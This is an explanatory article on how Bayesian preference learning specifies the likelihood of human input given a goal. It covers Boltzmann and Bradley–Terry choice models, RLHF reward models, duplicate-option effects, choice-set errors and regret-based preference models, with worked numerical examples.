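# The likelihood P(u|g) in Bayesian preference learning and why it is hard to specify

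## How human input becomes a belief about a goal

Bayesian preference learning is a group of methods by which a computer system infers what a person wants from what that person says or does. The system, or learner, starts with a list of goals the person might have and a probability for each. It treats every human input, whether an utterance, a comparison, a correction or a demonstration, as evidence, and raises the probability of the goals that would make that input likely. Designers use these methods because they cannot foresee what each user will want. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that gathers ingredients for a cake. Eggs, milk, sugar and flour will do for one person, another needs gluten-free flour, and a third wants strawberries.

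The calculation is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence comes in. With g for a goal and u for the human input, the rule is

P(g|u) = P(u|g) P(g) / Σ P(u|ĝ) P(ĝ)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the input. P(u|g) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with goal g would produce input u. The left-hand side, P(g|u), is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the input. The sum in the denominator runs over every goal ĝ on the learner's list, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one. A goal with a prior of zero has a posterior of zero whatever the input, and leaving a goal off the list has the same effect.

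The likelihood P(u|g) is easily confused with P(g|u), the probability of a goal given what the person said. For a fixed goal, the likelihoods sum to one across everything the person might have said, but for a fixed utterance they need not sum to one across goals. Specifying P(u|g) therefore means describing how someone with a given goal talks and behaves.

### The same words, two conclusions

Suppose a household assistant is about to fetch someone a snack and considers two possible goals, something sweet and something savoury. The person says "I'd like a treat". The designer has assumed that people say this with probability 0.30 if they want something sweet and 0.10 if they want something savoury.

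| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of the utterance | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Savoury | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The assistant fetches a biscuit. Another designer, who grew up in a house where a treat meant cheese or crisps, might swap the two likelihoods. The products would then be 0.05 and 0.15, and the probability of sweet would fall to 0.25. The conclusion reverses although the person's words and the priors are the same, and we can't tell from those words alone which designer was right.

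Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. If the first designer had set them to 0.03 and 0.01, the posterior for sweet would still be 0.75, because the common factor cancels in the fraction. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so even prior odds and a ratio of three give posterior odds of three to one. This makes the designer's job somewhat easier, because the designer only needs to know how many times more often one kind of person says "I'd like a treat" than the other, not how often people say it out of all the sentences of English.

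Further evidence can correct a bad prior, but it can also compound an error in the likelihood. Suppose the person wants something sweet, but the assistant starts with a prior of only 0.2 for that goal. If each utterance has a likelihood ratio of three in favor of the goal, one utterance raises the probability to 0.43, two raise it to 0.69 and three to 0.87. If the assistant instead starts at 0.5 but inverts the ratio to one third, the same three utterances lower the probability to 0.25, then 0.10, then 0.04. Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that the inputs are independent given the goal, which is itself part of specifying the likelihood. A person who says "treat" three times in one conversation may simply like the word, in which case the repetitions are not independent evidence of the goal.

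### Rewards, policies and long-running tasks

A request for a snack is a single choice, but much of what people do takes many steps, and each action makes sense only in view of the later ones. Researchers call this a sequential decision problem and usually formalize it as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP specifies the states the world can be in, the actions open to the person, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and usually a discount factor, a number below one that reduces the weight of later rewards. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state is the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. Harder shots have less certain results, and the player loses one point for every stroke.

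A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. In golf, each stroke counts as minus one. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it may name one action or give probabilities for several. A golfer who deliberately hits short of a pond is following a policy that gives up distance, but the reward function counts only strokes. A learner that looked at this one shot without its consequences would wrongly infer that the golfer prefers short shots.

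Planning derives a policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Inferring the reward function can be more useful than copying the behaviour when circumstances change. If a golf course moves a pond, for example, a golfer's old shots become a poor guide, but the golfer still wants a low score. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), accordingly call the reward function the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task.

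Some behaviour gives the learner no information about the goal, however good its model of planning. Baker and colleagues also describe a head chef who sends a line cook for two raw eggs, which could be used in a frittata or a soufflé. If the order is equally probable under both goals, the likelihood ratio is one and the posterior does not change.

### From mazes to assistants

Several fields arrived at this kind of inference separately. Economists have long used dynamic discrete choice models to estimate people's preferences from their choices over time. In machine learning, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave procedures for extracting a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields' models have converged on similar mathematics.

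Cognitive scientists studying how people understand one another's actions proposed that an observer runs a model of planning in reverse. They called this inverse planning, by analogy with the idea that vision is computer graphics in reverse. In 2005 Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, showed sixteen observers animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall. In one condition the mouse always took a fairly direct path, and in the other it always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle. The first animation was the same in both conditions, and all the observers initially expected the direct route. Those who then saw the detours grew more confident with each animation that the mouse would make another. Bayes' rule gives this pattern if the simple goal has the higher prior and the detours are more likely under the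 more complicated goal.

In the 2009 study, sixteen participants watched figures move through mazes towards one of three marked goals and rated, at pauses along the way, where each figure was heading. Some mazes had a gap in the wall. When a figure walked around the wall instead of through the gap, the participants and Baker and colleagues' model both gave a lower rating to the goal it could have reached by going straight through, so the route it did not take counted as evidence.

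These experiments support the view that observers judge goals roughly as if others planned efficiently, with a little noise. They are not evidence that real people plan that way, because the observers watched animated figures whose paths the experimenters had designed. A learner that infers goals from real people's behavior depends on how those people plan.

Ramachandran and Amir applied Bayesian inference to IRL. Ordinary IRL looked for a single reward function, but they argued that a typical record of behaviour contains too little information to identify one. They put a prior on reward functions, treated an expert's actions as evidence, and assumed that an action was more probable the greater its long-run value to the expert. Their sampling procedure needs only the ratio of the posterior densities at two points, so it doesn't have to compute the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule. In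 tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The tests used simulated agents with mild flaws. One had not quite finished learning, and another looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat IRL and Bayesian inverse planning as two names for one approach.

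Google Maps has since used IRL on 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

Recent assistants apply Bayes' rule to speech as well as to actions. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to guess what someone in a household is trying to do, and rewards it for guesses under which the person's actions were probable. The paper traces this method to the 2009 maze study. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) can learn that a person wants a quick Italian dinner, observe the person boiling water, judge pasta more likely, and ask whether the sauce should be red or white. To choose a question, it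 needs the probability of each answer under each goal. For instance, someone making oatmeal is more likely to answer "warm" than "chilled", while someone making a parfait is more likely to answer "chilled".

The likelihood is still hard to obtain. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) update a belief about a user's intent by the same rule, but concede that they may lack both a trustworthy prior and a robust estimate of the likelihood. A language model can assign a probability to any sentence, but they note that this probability often changes with typos or the length of the text, which have no bearing on what the user wants. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a related problem, in which language models settle on one reading of a request too early. It says the posterior should stay broad as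 long as several readings are plausible.

### What a designer has to decide

After setting out Bayes' rule, Ma and colleagues ask, "what should the likelihood P(u|g) even be?" The usual likelihood assumes that people make approximately good choices. Ma and colleagues call this an oversimplification, because people "can be biased, myopic, or not even be aware of their internal reward". (Myopic people give later consequences too little weight.) Ma and colleagues instead derive the likelihood from a language model that simulates a person with a given goal. Writing down any P(u|g) involves at least five decisions.

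- How to represent goals. Earlier methods often used target locations or numerical weights in a reward function, which restricts what a learner can find out, so Ma and colleagues write goals as sentences. The wording of the list still matters: a person who asks for "something refreshing" fits neither "sweet" nor "savoury" very well.
- Which choice set to assume, meaning the options the person was choosing among. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, consider someone who switches a robot off. The act is informative because the person could have left the robot running.
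- What each input means. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes, and a sentence is not an outcome. Jeon and colleagues ask what the reward of "Do not go over the water" could be, and answer with a grounding function, a rule that maps the sentence to robot movements whose reward the learner can compute.
- Which choice rule connects rewards to behaviour. The most common is the Boltzmann, or noisily rational, model, in which people pick better options more often without always picking the best.
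- How the person errs, and how well the person knows what he or she wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, whom Ma and colleagues cite for their doubt, name loss aversion and the illusion of control among many known biases. Self-knowledge is a separate matter. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a film viewer who tries a range of genres before finding out that thrillers are the favourite. The early choices were exploration, and a learner that took them for settled taste would recommend the wrong films.

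IRL researchers call the assumed link from preferences to behaviour the behavioural model, and most of their algorithms use one of three standard versions, according to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). All three are idealisations, which in some cases changes the answer as completely as swapping 0.30 and 0.10 did. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If the likelihood allows only for random slips, daily smoking almost certainly indicates a strong wish to smoke, since random slips would not all favour smoking. The same behaviour is compatible with a wish to quit if the likelihood allows for temptation.

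## The default likelihood of noisily rational choice

The likelihood that allows only for random slips is the Boltzmann model. Its name comes from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the energies of gas molecules has the same shape. If a person with reward function r picks option c from a choice set C, the model gives that choice the probability

P(c|r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

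The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. Here the reward function r is the goal g, and the choice c is the human input u. When c is a sentence or a push on a robot's arm, r(c) means the reward of the outcome that the grounding function assigns to it. The exponential turns every reward, including a negative one, into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the weights favour higher rewards. If three snacks have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, the person picks them with probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. At β = 0 all three are equally likely, and as β grows the first snack's probability approaches one.

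In a task with many steps, the likelihood depends on an action's long-run value instead of its reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's version of IRL. The designer must then decide whether to assume that people foresee their own mistakes. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives a formula for each case. For example, avoiding a short path along a cliff edge is a small error if hikers expect never to misstep, but a sensible choice if they allow for missteps.

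### Comparing two options

Many learners ask people to compare just two options, a and b. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(β r(a)) then gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(a) − r(b))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show how much more a person wants one thing than another, but not how much they want either one.

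The same formula is the standard likelihood in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score, by maximizing the total log-probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the annotators' picks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One language model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. If the reward model scores the two answers equally, this pick has a probability of 0.5. The probability rises to 0.88 if the preferred answer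 scores two points higher, so training moves the scores in that direction.

This kind of fitting yields one best reward function, whereas a Bayesian learner would keep a probability for each candidate. Both use the same likelihood, so any error in it affects both. Liu and colleagues note that direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, also relies on the Bradley–Terry formula.

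### Where the formula comes from

The formula has several derivations, and the randomness has a different interpretation in each. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from an axiom about choice, now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under this axiom, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu may reduce both probabilities, but tea must remain twice as likely as coffee. It follows that each option has a fixed positive weight and that people choose it with probability proportional to that weight.

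Luce's axiom does not specify how the weights depend on rewards. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form by strengthening the axiom so that the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on the difference between their rewards. Suppose cake, fruit and crackers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a one-point gap makes the better option three times as likely to be chosen. Cake is then three times as likely as fruit, and fruit three times as likely as crackers, so cake is nine times as likely as crackers. Adding reward gaps therefore multiplies the probability ratios, and if better options are always more probable, only an exponential function has this property. In this example, β is the natural logarithm of three, about 1.1.

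The argument needs a third option. With only two, IIA is trivially true, and, as Pitis points out, many other increasing curves would satisfy it. The axiom therefore doesn't single out the Bradley–Terry formula for pairwise comparisons, where developers use it most. The choice of curve matters when someone makes a gross error. A curve based on the normal distribution can match the Bradley–Terry curve at a gap of one point, where both have the better option chosen 73 percent of the time. At a gap of five points, the Bradley–Terry curve gives the worse option a probability of 0.7 percent and the normal curve gives it 0.1 percent, so one careless click would be about six times stronger evidence under the normal curve.

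Economists derive the same formula from random utility. Each option has a base reward, and the person privately adds a random amount to each one and picks the option with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve used to model the largest of many values), the choice probabilities are exactly Boltzmann. Daniel McFadden made this the standard tool for studying choices such as how people travel to work. Pitis cites a 1977 proof by John Yellott that, with three or more options and independent noise from a single distribution, only Gumbel noise satisfies IIA.

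This account doesn't require anyone to be making a mistake. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong et al., 2023) gives the example of dinner recipes, where the base reward is a recipe's general appeal and the random part is one diner's taste. The formula then describes a diner drawn at random from the population, and any given diner may be perfectly consistent. The strong assumption is that the random parts are independent across recipes, since someone who likes one mushroom risotto more than most people do will probably feel the same about another.

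Jeon and colleagues instead derive the formula from the designer's ignorance. They start with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They model such a person as getting an average reward that is ε below the best available. Many patterns of choice have that average, and they select the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, because it adds no information beyond the average. The result is the Boltzmann model with a single value of β for each ε. With two options that have rewards of 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.05 to about β = 3. Someone who always chose the worst option would have a β of minus infinity.

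This gives β a concrete meaning, but the derivation is a rule for what to assume when the average shortfall is all a designer knows, and designers often know more. Simon's satisficer, for example, takes an option above a threshold, and one who took the first acceptable snack would favour whatever was at the front of the cupboard. The Boltzmann model can't represent that pattern unless position is part of the reward.

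Pitis's full derivation, published in July 2026, addresses a conflict with expected utility theory, in which the value of a lottery is the weighted average of its outcomes. By that rule, someone who gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.73 and otherwise 0 is in a situation worth 0.73, and could do better by always taking the 1. Pitis keeps the averaging rule for chance, where the world imposes the outcome, but allows the freedom to choose otherwise to have a value of its own. Pitis also adds an axiom that how often an agent picks an option depends only on how much value the agent would lose if the option disappeared. Together with IIA and the requirement that better options are more probable and never make a menu worse, this yields the Boltzmann formula. It also implies that having the choice is worth the average reward plus the entropy divided by β. In the example with β = 1, that is 0.73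 plus 0.58, or 1.31, which is more than the better option is worth alone.

Pitis offers these axioms as a standard for how an agent should choose, whereas Luce wanted to model how people do choose. Pitis leaves open why choice itself is valuable. The result is therefore a better argument for building artificial agents this way than for expecting people to behave like them. Designers can easily overlook that using this value in a likelihood for long tasks assumes people will make an effort to keep their options open. At β = 1, having ten equally good snacks to choose from would be worth 2.3 points more than having one.

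### What β does to a belief

None of these derivations determines the value of β. Pitis notes that doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can infer only the product of β and the rewards from choices. Whether a β of 3 is high or low therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

Suppose the scale is fixed, and a person chooses repeatedly between a sweet and a savoury snack. Under one goal the sweet snack has a reward of 1 and the savoury one 0, and under the other goal the rewards are swapped. Each sweet choice multiplies the odds in favour of the sweet goal by exp(β), and each savoury choice divides them by the same factor. After seven sweet choices and three savoury ones, sweet choices lead by four, so if the prior odds were even, the posterior odds in favour of the sweet goal are exp(4β).

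| β | Probability of choosing the better option | Odds for "sweet" after seven choices against three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 55 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 160,000 to 1 |

The ten choices are the same in every row. If a designer sets β to 3 for someone whose β is closer to 1, the learner will be almost certain after ten snacks, and it would take a long run of savoury choices to reverse its conclusion.

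The record suggests that a β of 3 is too high. A person who picks the better option 95 percent of the time has less than a 1 percent chance of picking it exactly seven times in ten. The posterior odds don't reflect this poor fit, because Bayes' rule only compares the goals with one another, and the record fits the savoury goal far worse. The β that best fits a 70 percent success rate is about 0.85, which gives odds of roughly 30 to 1. A β that is too low does less harm here, since the learner reaches the same conclusion but needs more choices.

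People also differ in how reliably they choose. Liu and colleagues describe reward models with a separate β for each annotator, so that careful annotators count for more. They object that one β per person is too coarse, because an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and not on others. Recent versions let β vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. Biased people are harder to fit, because no positive β makes a worse option more likely to be chosen than a better one.

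### Mistakes that look like preferences

Under the Boltzmann model, a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses, and its probability also depends on β and the other available options. The formula has no separate term for habit or ignorance.

Cundy and Filan describe someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but the person never thinks of it. Suppose the bicycle is better than the taxi by one point and β is 1. If the learner treats each trip as a choice between the taxi and the bicycle, the taxi has a probability of 0.27, and ten taxi trips have a probability of about two in a million. If the person instead preferred the taxi by one point, the same ten trips would have a probability of 4 percent. The learner therefore concludes, at odds of 22,000 to 1, that the person prefers the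 taxi. More taxi trips will strengthen this mistaken conclusion.

Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes the learner update more slowly. As with the daily smoker, the errors are all in the same direction, and under this formula the learner can only attribute that pattern to the reward. Cundy and Filan address this by modeling the person as choosing among whole routines as well as single actions.

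### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known objection to IIA goes back to a 1960 review of Luce's book by the economist Gerard Debreu. In the version that later became popular, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, so each has a probability of one half. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. The Boltzmann model now gives each of the three equally good options a probability of one third, so repainting the buses lowers the probability of driving from 50 to 33 percent. Pitis gives a similar example in which a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The ten paraphrases together get 91 percent of the probability, and the only response that differs gets 9 percent.

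This distorts a learner's inferences as well as its predictions. The denominator of the likelihood sums over the choice set, so adding copies of one option changes how much the learner can infer about the goal from a choice. McFadden's remedy, the nested logit model of 1978, sorts the options into groups. It treats the commuter as choosing between car and bus first and then picking a colour, so a blue bus takes passengers mainly from the red one. This works when the groups are obvious, but a robot arm can reach a cup along infinitely many paths that vary continuously, with no clear boundaries between groups.

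Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a version for such cases. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each path's weight by the total similarity between that path and all the available paths:

P(c|r, C) ∝ exp(r(c)) / Σ s(c, c′)

The function s is largest when two paths have the same features, such as their distance from an obstacle, and shrinks as the features diverge. Three identical paths each have their weight divided by three, so together they count as one option.

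Bobu and colleagues tested this on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and two equally short routes around it, and 47.5 percent of them went left. The other group saw the same grid with two more routes on the right, similar to the existing one. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, and LESS predicted no change from the first group. In fact, 41 percent went left. This is strong evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, but the group had only 37 people, too few to show whether the extra routes had a small effect or none. People also slightly favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

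The study also explains how the Boltzmann model misleads a learner. If a demonstrated path has many close neighbours, they all add to the denominator and the learner learns too little from the demonstration, whereas it learns too much from a path with few neighbours. A robot can't list every possible path, so designers estimate the denominator from a random sample, and what the robot infers then depends partly on which paths are in the sample.

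Bobu and colleagues tested LESS by having twelve people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In one task, they had to keep it away from a laptop. In that task, with samples of 100 paths or fewer, inferences from a single demonstration agreed better across samples with LESS than with the Boltzmann model. The difference disappeared at 300 paths. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They could not check accuracy, because they had no independent record of what the twelve people wanted. LESS also needs a list of the features that make two paths seem similar to people, and the designer could get that list wrong.

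### Near-copies in language models

Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer. Xu and colleagues showed how much this can harm a reward model, using a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. They collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4, then used GPT-4 to simulate annotators who chose a fuller answer about 70 percent of the time. When each training example contained one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of test cases. With one short answer and three fuller ones per example, its accuracy fell below 50 percent, worse than guessing.

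As with the red and blue buses, three similar answers split the 70 percent, about 23 percent each, while the one short answer gets the full 30 percent. Under IIA, an option that people choose more often must have a higher reward, so the reward model scored short answers above the ones most annotators wanted. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, but Xu and colleagues also prove that the same reversal happens in a simple model of two groups with opposite tastes.

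They add that the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairs, which make up most RLHF data. Near-copies don't distort the rewards fitted to pairs if all the annotators share one reward function and choose by the Bradley–Terry rule, but they can when annotators disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a freely fitted score for every answer, the rewards rank answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival, as in the Borda count voting rule. An answer's rank therefore depends on which rivals are in the pool, including any near-copies.

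Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer answer B to answer A, 75 percent prefer A to C, and 60 percent prefer B to C. If developers collect equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, B wins 60 percent of its comparisons and A wins 57.5 percent. Now they add a paraphrase of C, which loses to A and B as often as C does. B still wins 60 percent, but A rises to 63 percent and overtakes it, even though annotators' preferences between A and B have not changed.

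Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fitting method has this weakness and propose a correction similar to LESS. It gives less weight to answers that many others resemble, so adding a near-copy barely changes the fitted rewards. In a trial on answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators, near-copies affected the weighted method much less than the standard one. The guarantee depends on how the designer measures the distance between two answers, as Halpern and colleagues caution, so the designer still has to decide what counts as a copy.

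Despite these proposals, the plain Bradley–Terry formula remains the standard way to train reward models, according to both 2026 surveys, by Halpern and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Pitis knows of no version of RLHF that uses nested logit and calls using it an open direction. Some developers avoid the formula by using Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to give answers that people would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. This method works directly from the comparison probabilities without inferring a reward function, so it can handle majorities that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single set of rewards can represent. Exact copies don't affect its ideal solution, though near-copies can. However, the method gives a Bayesian learner no belief about what any one person wants.

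## Deciding what the person chose from and what the choice meant

A designer who uses the Boltzmann formula still has to specify the choice set and the grounding function. Jeon and colleagues offer a general recipe for both, which they call reward-rational choice. They treat every human input as a choice c from a set C, and write ψ(c) for the robot behaviour that the choice stands for. The likelihood is then

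P(c|r, C) ∝ exp(β r(ψ(c)))

If an option stands for several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. The recipe gives the following readings of five common inputs.

| Input | What the person could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two behaviours on display | The chosen behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
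| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot's arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Standing still for the rest of the task, or finishing the planned path |
| Sentence | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mix of all the paths that fit the instruction |

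Even for a demonstration, the designer can define the person's choice in more than one way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which still uses this recipe, treats a demonstration as a separate choice of action at each step instead of a single choice among whole paths.

For a correction, the main modelling decision is the grounding. Someone who briefly pushes a robot's arm down by ten centimetres presumably wants the mug it carries to stay low for longer than the push lasts, so the grounding spreads the change along the path before and after the push. The formula leaves out effort, so a person who pushes the arm only a short way because it is stiff will seem to want only a small change.

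Suppose someone switches off a robot that is about to pass close to a vase. If the person cares about the vase, stopping is worth three points more than carrying on. If not, carrying on is worth one point more, because the robot is fetching coffee. At β = 1, the person presses the button with probability 0.95 if they care about the vase and 0.27 if they don't, so a press raises the probability that they care from 50 to 78 percent. This conclusion would be unfounded if the phone had just rung and the robot was noisy, because the person may have wanted quiet. The model would have the right two options, but its grounding would leave out the noise.

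How a learner should interpret a sentence depends largely on what else the person could have said. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with wanting the robot never to move. But a person who wanted that would probably have told the robot to stay put, so a learner that considers the alternative instructions will give that interpretation less weight.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the kind of input a person chooses to give. If someone reaches for the off switch instead of pushing the robot or giving it a spoken instruction, that choice suggests that the robot's plan was not worth correcting. In their experiments with a simulated robot that chose which kind of input to request, demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

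### When the soup has sold out

Suppose an assistant is learning what someone likes for lunch and considers two goals equally likely. Under goal A, soup has a reward of 2, a sandwich 1 and a salad 0. Under goal B, the sandwich has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The person takes a sandwich, and β is 1.

| | Probability of a sandwich under A | Probability of a sandwich under B | Posterior for A |
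|---|---|---|---|
| Soup was available | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Soup had sold out | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

If soup was available, taking the sandwich is evidence against A, because a person with that goal would usually have taken the soup. If soup had sold out, the two goals predict the same choice and the assistant should learn nothing. An assistant that doesn't know about the shortage will still use the first row and wrongly infer that the person dislikes soup. After five such lunches, its probability for A is about 1 percent. Once soup is back, the person would have to choose it four days running before the assistant again considered A the more likely goal.

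The opposite mistake is milder here. An assistant that wrongly believes soup has sold out stays at 0.50, so it misses some real evidence but doesn't form a false belief about what the person prefers.

A stock list would solve the soup problem, but it would not help if the person failed to notice an option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack on the same shelf. A robot that includes both packs in the choice set infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

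### Which errors do most harm

Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by whether the learner's assumed set is too small, too large, or only partly overlaps with the real one. They also sort them by whether the best option in the two sets combined was available to the person or only assumed to be by the learner.

They compared the resulting five classes in simulation. A simulated person showed a robot a path across a small grid that contained lava and a goal square. The person always chose the best path in the real set, but the robot drew its conclusions as if the person had chosen from a different set. The researchers then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real set. Each class had 24 cases, six in each of four grids.

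| Could the person choose the best option? | Learner's assumed set | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

In every class the median loss was zero, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, and the worst case accounts for about half of it. Such losses can happen when every option the robot assumes the person had is at least as good as the one the person picked. In one example, the person had only two paths, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter paths with less lava were also available, so it inferred that the person wanted a long path with as much lava as possible.

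The small negative numbers mean that some errors helped. In the lunch example, if the person's goal is B, an assistant that wrongly believes soup was available moves towards the right answer, from 0.50 to 0.70. Freedman and colleagues prove that these gains and losses cancel out on average if the person would pick the same option from either set and each mistake is as likely as its reverse. A designer's mistakes probably aren't symmetrical, since it's easier to list what is on a shelf than what a shopper noticed.

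They suggest that designers err on the side of a large choice set, because this makes the partly overlapping errors less likely. The drawback is that a large set may include options the person could not have taken, which is the soup mistake. As the fourth row shows, this lost more reward on average than leaving out options when the best one was available. The main experiment used random choice sets. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that the person had also considered stopping elsewhere to avoid the lava. This wrong assumption reduced the reward by 0.666.

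### What people judge in a clip of behaviour

When a person compares two short clips of behaviour, both options are on the screen, but the designer still has to decide what the person was judging about them. Most methods assume that people judge the total reward collected during each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that they judge how good the decisions were. The paper describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before anything bad happens, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

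Knox and colleagues propose replacing summed reward with regret, the reward that the agent gives up by not acting optimally:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

The sum runs over the steps of the clip. V*(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s if it acts optimally from then on, and Q*(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The probability of preferring a clip keeps the Bradley–Terry form, with negative regret in place of reward.

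Suppose a delivery van loses one point per move until it arrives. In one clip it makes two moves towards its destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual likelihood gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the van wastes two moves and needs two more to undo them, so the regret model gives the first clip a 98 percent chance.

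To test this on people, the researchers taught participants the value of every event in a delivery game. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller values. Participants then compared pairs of clips, and the final dataset has 1,812 judgements from 50 people. On average, the regret model gave their actual choices a probability of about 57 percent, against 54 percent for summed reward and 50 percent for guessing. (These are geometric means, converted from the paper's losses of 0.57, 0.62 and 0.69.) The regret model describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. When the researchers used each model to learn reward functions from about 90 judgements or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than summed reward did. Both models did well with several hundred judgements.

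Summed reward can also miss a difference that changes which behaviour is best. Adding two points to every step does not change the comparison between two clips with the same number of steps, but it turns a penalty of one point per move into a reward of one point. A van that earns a point with every move should never arrive. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons would reveal the optimal behaviour if people judged by regret, but would not be guaranteed to if they judged by summed reward.

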